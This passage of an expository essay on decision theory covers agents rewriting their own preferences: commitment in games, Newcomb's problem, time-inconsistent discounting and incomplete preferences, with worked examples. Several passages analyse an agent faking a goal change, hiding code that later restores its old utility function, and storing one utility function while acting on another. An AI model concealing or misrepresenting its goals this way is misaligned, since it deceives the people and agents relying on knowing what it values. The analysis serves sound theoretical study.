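If A secretly came to value sales, B would still expect A to make 4 units and would make 4 itself. With the extra value of 3 per unit, A would make (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units. The price would be 2.5, and A's profit would be 13.75, down from 16, because the rewrite would distort A's choices without influencing B's.

This is why the evolutionary result changes when preferences are hidden. Heifetz and colleagues report that several groups of economists, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, have shown that maximising one's actual payoff is evolutionarily stable if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences.

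Most real cases would lie between perfect visibility and none. Heifetz and colleagues study one such case by adding noise to an example much like the duopoly, but in which each player's action affects the other less. Each player gets a signal of the other's disposition that is wrong by a random amount, up to a fixed limit. The dispositions still don't die out. In a working-paper version, they found similar results when players can't observe each other's preferences at all in some of their encounters. These results come from a specific game with a single equilibrium, and the authors could not extend them to games in general. But the results suggest that an agent can gain from rewriting its preferences even if others see the change imperfectly.

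An agent would often do even better by faking the change. Suppose B wrongly believes that A has come to value sales, so B makes 3 units, expecting A to make 6. A still wants only profit, so it makes 4.5 units. The price will be 4.5 and A will earn 20.25, more than the 18 it would earn by actually changing.

Miller and colleagues recognise that agents benefit from misrepresenting their goals, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent could publish its code, or a group of agents could submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions. An agent might also represent its goals more simply so that others can check them more easily. Its behaviour would give some evidence too, since to hide what it wanted it would have to keep acting against its own interests.

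Even a real change may not last. An agent could adopt a new utility function and hide a program near its code that would later restore the old one. The changed agent wouldn't want to go back, so it would have a reason to search for such programs, even if it didn't remember planting one. Miller and colleagues note that the resources spent on these precautions and the suspicions of others make the original change less valuable.

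### Sharing goals and changing them again

Two agents can also make a deal in which each adopts part of the other's goal. In the duopoly, if both firms come to value their combined profit, each can make 3 units and earn 18, more than the 16 each earned as rivals. But if only A changes, it will want total output to be 6 units however the two divide it, while B will still want to maximize its own profit. A ends up making nothing, and B makes all 6 units and earns 36. A therefore has to be sure that B will change too.

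Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. Each rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted than it would without the alliance. Then they meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose a war would leave 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared goal, war is worth ½ × 200 + ½ × 200 = 200 and giving in is worth ½ × 1,000 = 500, so both allies give in. The agent that began as a paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved of both changes when it made them. As with Gandhi's pills, an agent that judges each change separately can reach a result it would have rejected at the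 start.

The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a clause to its new utility function that forbade any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. However, such a clause might weaken the alliance, because a thumbtack maximiser has less reason to trust a partner that can still veto or undo later changes for the sake of paperclips.

Miller and colleagues also consider a much harsher environment, in which many agents with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. If putting more weight on influencing others brings in more resources, every survivor will have put nearly all its weight there, leaving little of its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe convergence on a single utility function as only a possibility, and the agents could avoid it by agreeing to limit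 the competition. The conclusion also depends on even a small disadvantage being fatal. If agents could survive small disadvantages, an agent would stop rewriting itself once further changes would do more harm than good by its original standard.

### Newcomb's problem

Others may respond to how an agent makes decisions as well as to what it values. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which is central to *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010). A nearly perfect predictor has put money in two boxes, and you can take either Box A alone or both. Box B always contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only Box A, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

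Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so taking Box B as well adds $1,000 whatever Box A contains. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Someone who takes only Box A should expect to find $1,000,000 there, so the theory recommends leaving Box B.

Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to leave richer. Evidential theorists count this in their favour. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone can get rich by being irrational if someone pays them for it. Meacham finds this reply consistent but not very satisfying.

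A causal decision theorist that can modify itself before the prediction can work out what to do then without settling the argument. Suppose it is Monday, the predictor will scan the agent's code on Tuesday, and the agent will choose on Wednesday. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday to take only Box A, this will *cause* the predictor to expect that choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the rewritten agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Without the rewrite, it can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite, as it would for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%.

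If the predictor scanned the agent on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect the prediction, so by its own standard it would lose $1,000 by becoming an agent that takes only Box A. According to causal decision theory, the agent should therefore rewrite itself to take only Box A if the predictor scans it after the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise.

The dated rule is neither causal nor evidential decision theory. On Wednesday, an agent following it may face two predictors with the same record of accuracy and identical-looking boxes, and treat them differently because one scanned the agent on Sunday and the other on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist would take only one box from each.

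Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively consistent in this situation. An agent that follows it would replace it with a rule that sometimes rejects the option with the best causal effects. Its defenders can say that following the theory was right at each point, because the rewrite had the best effects on Monday, just as taking both boxes would have had on Wednesday. Even so, an agent that followed the theory on Monday would no longer follow it on Wednesday.

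Evidential decision theory can fail the same test. Suppose Box A is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave Box B behind even after seeing the $1,000,000. Once an evidential decision theorist sees the money, leaving Box B behind is no longer evidence that Box A is full, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and does not fill Box A. Before the scan, the agent would therefore want to become one that leaves Box B behind.

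### Is it a defect to need binding?

An agent that rewrites itself before the scan commits itself to a future choice. Philosophers disagree about whether it counts against a theory of rational choice if its followers do badly when they can't commit themselves this way.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend the view that it doesn't. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that the offers end after two minutes. A whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

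Taking one more piece can't make a finite number of pieces infinite, so Eve does better by accepting each offer, as long as her other choices don't depend on this one. If she reasons this way every time, she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first ten pieces, she would eat more than 99.9% of the apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve isn't irrational. They write, in a passage Meacham quotes, that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

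The principle would help causal decision theorists with Newcomb's problem, at least if binding includes commitments made before the prediction. They could say that they end up poor only when they can't bind themselves in time. The principle would also weaken the case for requiring a decision theory to recommend itself, because recommending binding would no longer count as a defect in a theory.

Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that it has similar problems to earlier defences of decision theories that appealed to "mixed acts", in which an agent lets chance choose between its options. He also notes that, without a restriction, the principle would excuse absurd theories, such as one that tells agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and *minimise* it if they can't. The principle would excuse this theory because its terrible advice affects only agents that can't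 bind themselves.

How much this dispute matters for self-modifying agents depends on what binding is. Meacham distinguishes having an extra option, such as a device that will carry out a chosen plan, from having the willpower to stick to the plan. Willpower doesn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory at every step, since it can't stick to a plan when the theory requires abandoning it. Rewriting one's own code is an extra option, so an agent with full access to its code could avoid Eve's disaster if it made the change before too many offers had passed, but it could not use that access to influence Sunday's prediction.

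### Choosing policies instead of preferences

An agent might not need to rewrite itself if, from the start, it chose whole policies rather than the act that is best now. Such an agent would pick the policy that is best overall, including the effects of others' expectations about it, and then follow that policy.

In the blackmail case, if only 10% of blackmailers would threaten an agent that refuses to pay, an agent that refuses loses an average of 10, while one that pays loses 30. An agent that chooses between policies will therefore refuse, even when it faces one of the few blackmailers who threaten it anyway. Its utility function hasn't changed, and it still regards a loss of 100 as worse than a loss of 30. Its decision rule makes it refuse, so it doesn't need the earlier penalty for giving in.

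Bostrom argues that an evidential decision theorist might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same and would therefore be kind to it. He notes that it might get an equivalent result by acting at every moment as if it had the altruistic goal, without changing its real one.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice depends on the point in time from which it evaluates its policies. If it asks on Monday which policy will have the best effects from then on, it will adopt the dated rule and take both boxes from the predictor that scanned it on Sunday. To take one box from that predictor, it must ask which policy would have been best to have all along. Causal decision theorists will object that this means giving up $1,000 to influence something that has already happened. The reply is that agents who choose this way usually find $1,000,000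 in the box. Miller and colleagues mention causal, evidential and functional decision theory as candidates for the rule a fully rational AI would use, and expect the answer to matter for blackmail, but they don't pursue the question.

An agent that chooses policies still has to convince others that it will follow them. A blackmailer who doesn't know about the agent's policy has no reason to hold back, and the agent may find it easier to prove what it wants than what it will do. Nobody could check a whole policy by observation, because it covers every possible situation, whereas a penalty for giving in might be one line of code in the agent's preferences. A policy that requires the agent to act against its preferences may also look less reliable than a preference for acting that way.

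Suppose 40% of blackmailers would threaten an agent that only announced a policy of refusing, but only 10% would threaten one that had visibly changed its preferences to penalize giving in. The agent loses 30 if it pays, an average of 40 if it announces the policy, and an average of 10 if it adds the penalty. An agent choosing among these policies will therefore start by changing its preferences.

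This advantage would disappear if others could read all the agent's code. A utility function alone doesn't reveal what an agent will do, because the agent could store one function and act on another, or ignore its utilities altogether. To predict its behaviour, others have to examine the rule that turns its utilities into actions. They may then be able to confirm that it follows its policies as easily as they could confirm a change in its preferences, in which case changing its preferences gains it nothing further.

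Choosing policies also can't help when others care about the agent's goals themselves. The villain with the scanner demands only that the agent rewrite its utility function to the one he specifies, so even an agent that evaluates whole policies may do best by complying.

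## What does an agent do when its preferences shift with time?

An agent can have a reason to rewrite its preferences even when nobody else is watching, because those preferences may be about to change by themselves. The usual example is impatience. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the later self ranks the remaining options differently from the earlier self even though both have the same information.

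### Two rewards

Suppose an agent assigns a value of A/(1 + D) to a reward of size A that will arrive in D days. This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human impatience. On day 10, the agent will choose between a reward of 10 that day and a reward of 15 on day 12.

| Day on which the agent compares them | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 12 | Preferred reward |
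|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 15 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Neither |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10 |

The agent's preferences between the two rewards change even though the formula stays the same. On day 0, a unit of reward on day 10 counts for about 1.18 times as much as a unit on day 12. By day 10, it counts for 3 times as much. The agent will therefore change its mind if the day-12 reward is between 1.18 and 3 times as large as the day-10 reward.

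The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to whether an agent weights a future day by its date or by how far away it is. For example, he might give extra weight to drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday. A weight based on the date stays the same as the day approaches, while one based on distance usually grows. Strotz showed that an agent who weights days by distance will in general stick to its plans only if each extra day reduces the weight by the same proportion. This is exponential discounting, which textbooks usually treat as the rational kind.

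Doubt about living to collect a reward is a belief, not a preference, and it can't explain much impatience. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, and who always values a second block as much as the first. If doubt were the whole explanation, this person would have to think they had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

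### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose the agent gets two more offers today. It can trade its day-10 choice for 1 unit of reward now, or give up 0.1 units for a lock that will stop it from taking the 10 units.

| Agent | What it does today | What it does on day 10 | Result by today's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Turns down both offers | Takes the 10 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated, if there is no lock | Takes the 1 | Has no choice to make | 1.00 |
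| Sophisticated, if there is a lock | Buys the lock | Waits for the 15 | 1.05 |
| Resolute | Turns down both offers | Waits for the 15 | 1.15 |

The naive agent assumes that it will follow whichever plan looks best now. It turns down the 1 because it expects to wait for the 15, but then it doesn't wait. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who always plans to quit later and so never quits. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more, so it never collects the reward.

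The sophisticated agent predicts what it will do on day 10 and plans around it. Strotz distinguished two ways to do this. In "consistent planning", the agent chooses the best plan it will actually follow, which here means taking the 1. In "precommitment", it restricts its later choices, as with the lock. Strotz used precommitment himself when he had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

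An agent that foresees its later choices may still have more than one consistent plan. The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example could expect its later selves to collect at every odd step or at every even step. Either expectation would be self-confirming, because each self will wait if it expects the next one to collect, and will collect otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter give this as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent preferences.

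The resolute agent gets the best result by today's values because it sticks to the plan without the burden of binding itself in advance. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates its appeal with Ulysses, who sensibly has himself tied to the mast because he knows that he would otherwise stay with the sirens. He would do better if he could listen untied and then sail home.

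On day 10, the resolute agent has to pass up a reward it values at 10 for one it values at 5. It can't do this if it always chooses by its current preferences, and if it doesn't, we need to explain why an old plan should outweigh what it wants now. An agent that can rewrite itself doesn't have to settle this question. It can see on day 0 that waiting would better serve the values it has then, and modify itself so that it will wait.

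### What the agent would turn itself into

The simplest rewrite is to keep today's weights and attach them to calendar dates. The agent would value a reward on day *t* at 1/(1 + *t*) per unit, counting from today, and would never restart the count. On day 10 it would still value the reward of 10 at 0.91 and the reward of 15 at 1.15, so it would wait. Its preferences would be static because the same utility function would rank histories every day.

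This rewrite is better than a lock if circumstances might change. Suppose the agent learns on day 9 that the later reward has shrunk from 15 to 11. By its day-0 weights, 11 on day 12 is worth 0.85, so it should take the 10. The rewritten agent will, but the locked one must wait for the 11. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often. An agent with fixed weights can still choose the best of any new opportunities, but it can't adopt new tastes, even though it might later have good reason to.

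The agent would not choose exponential discounting, because any exponential function would sometimes make it choose against its present preferences. By its present weights, tomorrow counts for 1/2 as much as today, day 11 for 11/12 as much as day 10, and day 101 for 101/102 as much as day 100. No constant proportion fits all three. If the agent adopted a daily factor of 1/2, it would take the 10 on day 10, because the 15 would then be worth only a quarter as much, or 3.75. With a factor of 0.95, it would wait for the 15, but it would also turn down 10 today for 11 tomorrow, which it now values at only 5.5.

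The rewritten agent may look as though its preferences are still changing. On day 0, it will choose 10 now over 11 tomorrow. On day 10, it will choose to wait for the 11, because under its fixed weights 10 on day 10 is worth 0.909 and 11 on day 11 is worth 0.917. It has become more patient without any change to its utility function, just as an agent can repaint a wall on New Year's Day because it always wanted the colour to change then.

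### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly which weights are time-consistent. Let *d*(*k*, *t*) be the weight that the agent on day *k* gives to a reward on day *t*, and let day 1 be the first day. The agent will stick to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each day *k*, there is a number α such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = α × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards.

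Later selves may change the weights only by scaling them all by the same factor. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same amount. If the ratio between the weights on two dates did change, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward on each date, sized so that the first self preferred one and a later self preferred the other. The two rewards on days 10 and 12 are an example.

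Exponential discounting follows if we also assume that weights depend only on how far away a reward is. The second day's weight for day *t* + 1 then equals the first day's weight for day *t*, since both rewards are equally far away. By the theorem, it also equals α times the first day's weight for day *t* + 1. Each weight on the first day is therefore a constant 1/α times the one before.

Without that assumption, any set of first-day weights can be time-consistent if the agent keeps each weight attached to its date. For example, an agent could give equal weight to every day until a fixed date and none to any day after it. Consistency over time is therefore a poor argument for exponential discounting in an agent that can fix its weights, because it supports any other fixed weights equally well.

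Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small inconsistencies do little harm. The first self's loss is limited by the total difference between the weights that successive selves use, so rounding errors, for example, can't lead to endless delay.

Even large changes in the weights can matter little. Suppose a hyperbolic agent has 33 units of food for three days, and its utility for each day's food is the logarithm of the amount, weighted by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On day 0 its best plan is to eat 18, 9 and 6. On day 1 it weights the last two days by 1 and 1/2, so it eats 10 and then 5. A sophisticated agent would foresee this change but still eat 18, 10 and 5, because with this utility function its best first meal is the same either way. An observer who saw only the meals could explain them with fixed weights in the proportions 18 : 10 : 5. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls changing preferences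 "effectively consistent" if they lead to a plan the agent does not revise. By rewriting itself, the agent here could only move one unit of food from day 1 to day 2.

### Limits and linked decisions

Armstrong considers unstable preferences more generally in *Closest stable alternative preferences*. He calls it "almost a theorem" that an agent that maximises expected utility is stable under self-modification, with exceptions such as social pressure. He is more confident of the converse, that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is under pressure to become equivalent to one that does, because in some situations its preferences would lead it to give up resources for nothing.

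A time-inconsistent agent can get into this position too. Suppose our agent starts with a right to the reward of 10. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for the reward of 15 for a fee of 0.2. On day 10, the trader offers to swap back for a fee of 4. A naive agent accepts both trades, so it pays 4.2 in total and ends up with the reward it started with.

Pettigrew argues that being open to such exploitation doesn't make an agent irrational. He compares the agent to someone who would pay for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, then pay again in the afternoon to swap it for a ticket to *In the Heights* that was free all along. This person would lose money if offered both trades, but has no particular reason to expect them. The same point limits Armstrong's argument, since an agent that expects no such offers has little to gain by guarding against them. But our agent has a reason to change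 even if no trader ever appears, because on day 0 it expects to lose the difference between 1.15 and 0.91.

Armstrong describes two ways an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could protect itself. It could keep its preferences but remember its past decisions, and go against its preferences whenever following them would make it lose in this way. After paying for the first swap, such an agent would refuse to pay for the second. The agent could instead choose among all possible policies at the start, judging each by its expected consequences. On day 0, it would then wait for the 15 even if it had made no earlier trades.

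Real agents can't remember everything or compare every policy. Armstrong suggests that agents with different limits on memory, computing power or how far ahead they can look would end up with different stable preferences. The pressure on an agent also grows with the number of related decisions it makes, from none for a single decision to a great deal for trillions.

Both effects appear if we offer the hyperbolic agent a choice between 10 at once and 15 a day later, and repeat the offer every second day, starting today. Today the agent prefers to take the first 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to it, but to wait for the 15 in every later offer.

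- An agent that can store a weight for each date will take the 10 today and wait every time after that.
- An agent that can store only one rule for all the offers must either always take the 10 or always wait. Waiting costs it 2.5 today. The benefits of waiting on later occasions add up to 2.40 if there are six more offers and 2.67 if there are seven. It will therefore become impatient if it expects seven offers in total, and patient if it expects eight.

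Strotz noticed that people often choose something like the first solution, such as resolving to start saving more next month. He pointed out that the United States Army usually offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted.

Armstrong's essay proposes research rather than reporting results. The example supports his suggestion that an agent's limits affect what it turns into, but it doesn't show how far a real agent would move from its original preferences. He argues we should ask what a given unstable design would turn into, and whether the result would keep the features that made the design attractive.

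### The self that decides

What the agent does on day 10 depends on when it first becomes able to rewrite itself. An agent that gains this ability on day 6 will fix weights that favor the 15, while one that gains it on day 8 will fix weights that favor the 10. Apart from the two-day delay, the two agents could have the same code and live in the same world.

The first self to act will probably determine how later selves choose. Once it has fixed the weights, every later self will rank the remaining options as it did, so preference shifts will no longer give them a reason to change the weights. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest living brother controls the income from an estate and the oldest dies each year. Each head of the family has his own favourites and knows that the next will have others. The first who can set up an irrevocable trust can decide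 how the money is divided for as long as the family lasts.

### Do later selves have a complaint?

A later self can object to a binding commitment because it still wants what the commitment rules out. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to charity after he retires, but he expects that by then he will want his children to have the money. If he signs, he will disagree with the arrangement in retirement and still have to live with it.

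If the agent rewrites its preferences instead, its later self won't object on day 10. But this doesn't show that the rewrite was fair to the later self, because the agent would also have approved on day 10 if it had made its impatient preferences permanent on day 8. A better test is whether the earlier self had any claim to decide for the later one.

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of those selves' utilities. For the two rewards, the weight needed to favour waiting depends on how we compare the utilities of the day-0 and day-10 selves. If we use the raw numbers, the day-0 self gains 0.24 from waiting and the day-10 self loses 5, so the day-0 self would need over 95% of the weight. If we rescale each self's utilities so that its better option scores 1 and its worse option 0, the day-0 self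 needs just over half. Strotz also saw the difficulty of comparing selves, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and that comparing their interests is as hard as comparing those of different people.

Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that personal identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. The weaker the connection between two stages of a life, the less the earlier one's commitments bind the later one. Parfit also defended discounting, arguing that we may care less about a distant future self because we will share fewer memories, beliefs and hopes with it. Weak connections therefore help justify the earlier self's impatience, but they also weaken its claim to decide for the later self.

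These connections may also produce the kind of weights that cause reversals. Pettigrew reports an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that we forget many things between a minute and an hour from now, but after a year, another hour hardly changes what we remember. Weights that follow our connections will therefore fall steeply at first and then level off, much as in hyperbolic discounting. If the agent fixes such weights on day 0, they will no longer match its connections by day 10, so it will keep discounting without the reason Parfit gave for doing so.

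An earlier self may have a stronger claim if it gave something up. Pettigrew argues that a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves should give some weight to their preferences. For example, someone whose younger self stayed at home to study while her friends went bowling should give some weight to what that younger self wanted. By this principle, a self that spent years making it possible to rewrite the agent safely might have a claim on its successors, but one that merely existed when the tools arrived would not.

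Strotz doubted that these questions had answers, but he suggested a practical rule. He thought people judge well between two distant dates and badly between the present and the future, so he would let them bind themselves only if the commitment began a couple of years later. On a shorter scale, this rule would let our agent choose on day 0 between rewards on days 10 and 12, but not between rewards on days 0 and 1. Someone else would have to enforce the rule, because an agent that first gained the power to rewrite itself on day 8 would want the earlier reward and would have no reason of its own to defer to its day-0 preference.

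## Would an agent with incomplete preferences complete them?

A trader can exploit an agent whose preferences shift over time. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become expected utility maximisers to avoid this and any other kind of exploitation. His argument is persuasive for circular preferences but much weaker for incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

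### Paying to go in circles

Omohundro's traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she lives in Memphis and will pay $100 for any move she prefers, she will pay to move to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and end up where she started with $300 less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Any ranking of the three cities from best to worst would stop the circling. There are six such rankings, and the argument gives her no reason to choose one over another. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point about a similar case involving taxi rides.

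Avoiding circles isn't enough to give an agent a utility function. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
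- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when each is one prize in an otherwise identical lottery.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

None of these conditions is about exploitation. Writers on AI often claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse for it than others available. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The Complete Class Theorem comes close, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley thinks that Omohundro overlooked completeness in a 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, and traces the mistake to that paper.

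That leaves money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four conditions, but all except those for completeness assume that the agent's preferences are already complete. The case for expecting a utility function therefore depends heavily on whether a trader can exploit an agent with gaps in its ranking.

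### The egg and the album

In Thornley's example, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she doesn't prefer one to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. She prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B. No utility function can describe this, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, while A+ would need more than A.

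Suppose she starts with A+. A trader offers her B in exchange, and since she has no preference between the two, she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and if she accepts that too, she ends up with A and is a dollar worse off than when she started.

However, the traveller prefers every move she pays for, whereas the woman can accept or refuse either trade without acting against her preferences. If she refuses either one, she avoids the loss.

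Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks this pump and every other pump that exploits gaps. The woman has given up A+, so she will not accept A and keeps the album.

He also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down X and can now choose only Y or Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, so it would have kept X instead of facing this choice.

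Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past. If the woman might swap the album for the egg had she never owned the extra dollar, he argues, then having owned it should not stop her. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this matters little to someone designing a machine, who needs to know only whether the machine can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can.

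A commenter on the 2023 essay complained that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness itself. The rule shows that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without becoming exploitable, but the agent might still close them for other reasons.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, using a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan or was worse than another at an earlier stage. It may then follow any remaining plan. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

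The result holds for naive and sophisticated agents. It also covers agents that are unsure what will happen, although for naive agents Petersen assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. In place of full transitivity, he needs only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

An agent that follows such a rule might still gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. The woman who gave up A+ for the album can no longer accept A, so her past choice rules out an option that her preferences alone would allow. If enough choices did this, she would behave as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this "trammelling".

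He argues that an agent doesn't complete its preferences when it knows its options in advance or can assign probabilities to them. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

Petersen proves limits on trammelling for agents that discover possibilities they had never considered. If an agent discovers only new routes to outcomes it already knew about, its choices between unranked outcomes remain as arbitrary as before. If it discovers new outcomes, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice. But suppose its options fall into three groups, such as eggs, albums and paintings, and it can compare options only within a group. Then there will always be at least three options between which its choice remains arbitrary.

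### Two parts with a veto

Even an agent that no trader can exploit may miss opportunities. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this gives agents with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change.

Suppose a machine values paperclips and staples but has no exchange rate between them, so it rejects any change that would reduce its stock of either. A customer is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will offer the machine 3 paperclips for 1 staple, and if it lands tails, 3 staples for 1 paperclip. The machine would reject either swap, but it can also choose its policy before the toss.

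| Policy | Average change in paperclips | Average change in staples |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 0 | 0 |
| Allow only the swap on heads | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Allow only the swap on tails | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Allow both swaps | +1 | +1 |

Before the toss, both parts of the machine prefer allowing both swaps to vetoing both. After the toss, the swap will make one part worse off, and that part will prefer to veto it. The machine therefore gains by committing in advance to allow both swaps. One simple way is to adopt a single utility function that counts paperclips and staples equally, since each swap then adds 2 to the total.

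Wentworth and Lorell's own example shows what to do when the opportunities are less balanced. John and David are sharing a pizza and can trade one topping for another. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, while John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any from anchovy to pepperoni.

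Suppose there is a 20% chance that John and David will have mushroom and someone will offer them anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and someone will offer them pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would usually get pepperoni instead of anchovy, and his expected utility would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. But John could give up his veto in exchange for a one-in-four chance that David gives up his. They would still get anchovy 80% of the time, but they would get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%, which would raise each one's expected utility by 0.2.

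Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar deal is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. With the right probabilities, the deal shifts some of the chance of the worse option to the better one and changes nothing else. If the agent's preferences contain no such trio, a utility function already describes them. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no reason to change, though they present the argument as informal.

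### Does the agent need a utility function to make the deal?

In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley blamed the missed opportunities on the vetoes, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. He proposed that an agent instead reject a series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every part of the agent and better for at least one. Under this rule, John and David would not stay with mushroom if they knew they could trade it for anchovy and then trade anchovy for pepperoni.

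The paperclip-and-staple machine can do something similar by choosing a whole plan before the toss. It will reject "veto both", because "allow both" is better for both parts. It may choose any of the other three plans, none of which requires an exchange rate. When the coin lands, it will have no preference between swapping and not swapping, so it can follow its plan without acting against its preferences.

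The machine does have to remember which plan it chose. Otherwise, it might still veto both swaps, refusing the one on heads because that fits the plan of allowing only tails, and the one on tails because that fits the plan of allowing only heads.

Wentworth answered that agents often don't know which trades are coming. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley had already argued that an agent that is unaware of a missed opportunity has no reason to rewrite itself because of it. But Wentworth pointed out that an agent can care about the future without knowing what it will be offered. Petersen's theorems cover many such cases, provided that the agent can assign probabilities to the offers, as the machine does with the coin.

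A utility function may still be more convenient than a plan for every possible offer, which might be too long to store. "Count paperclips and staples equally" is a short instruction that covers every future swap, including ones the machine hasn't anticipated. An agent with limited memory might therefore complete its preferences, much as a satisficer might become a maximiser for convenience.

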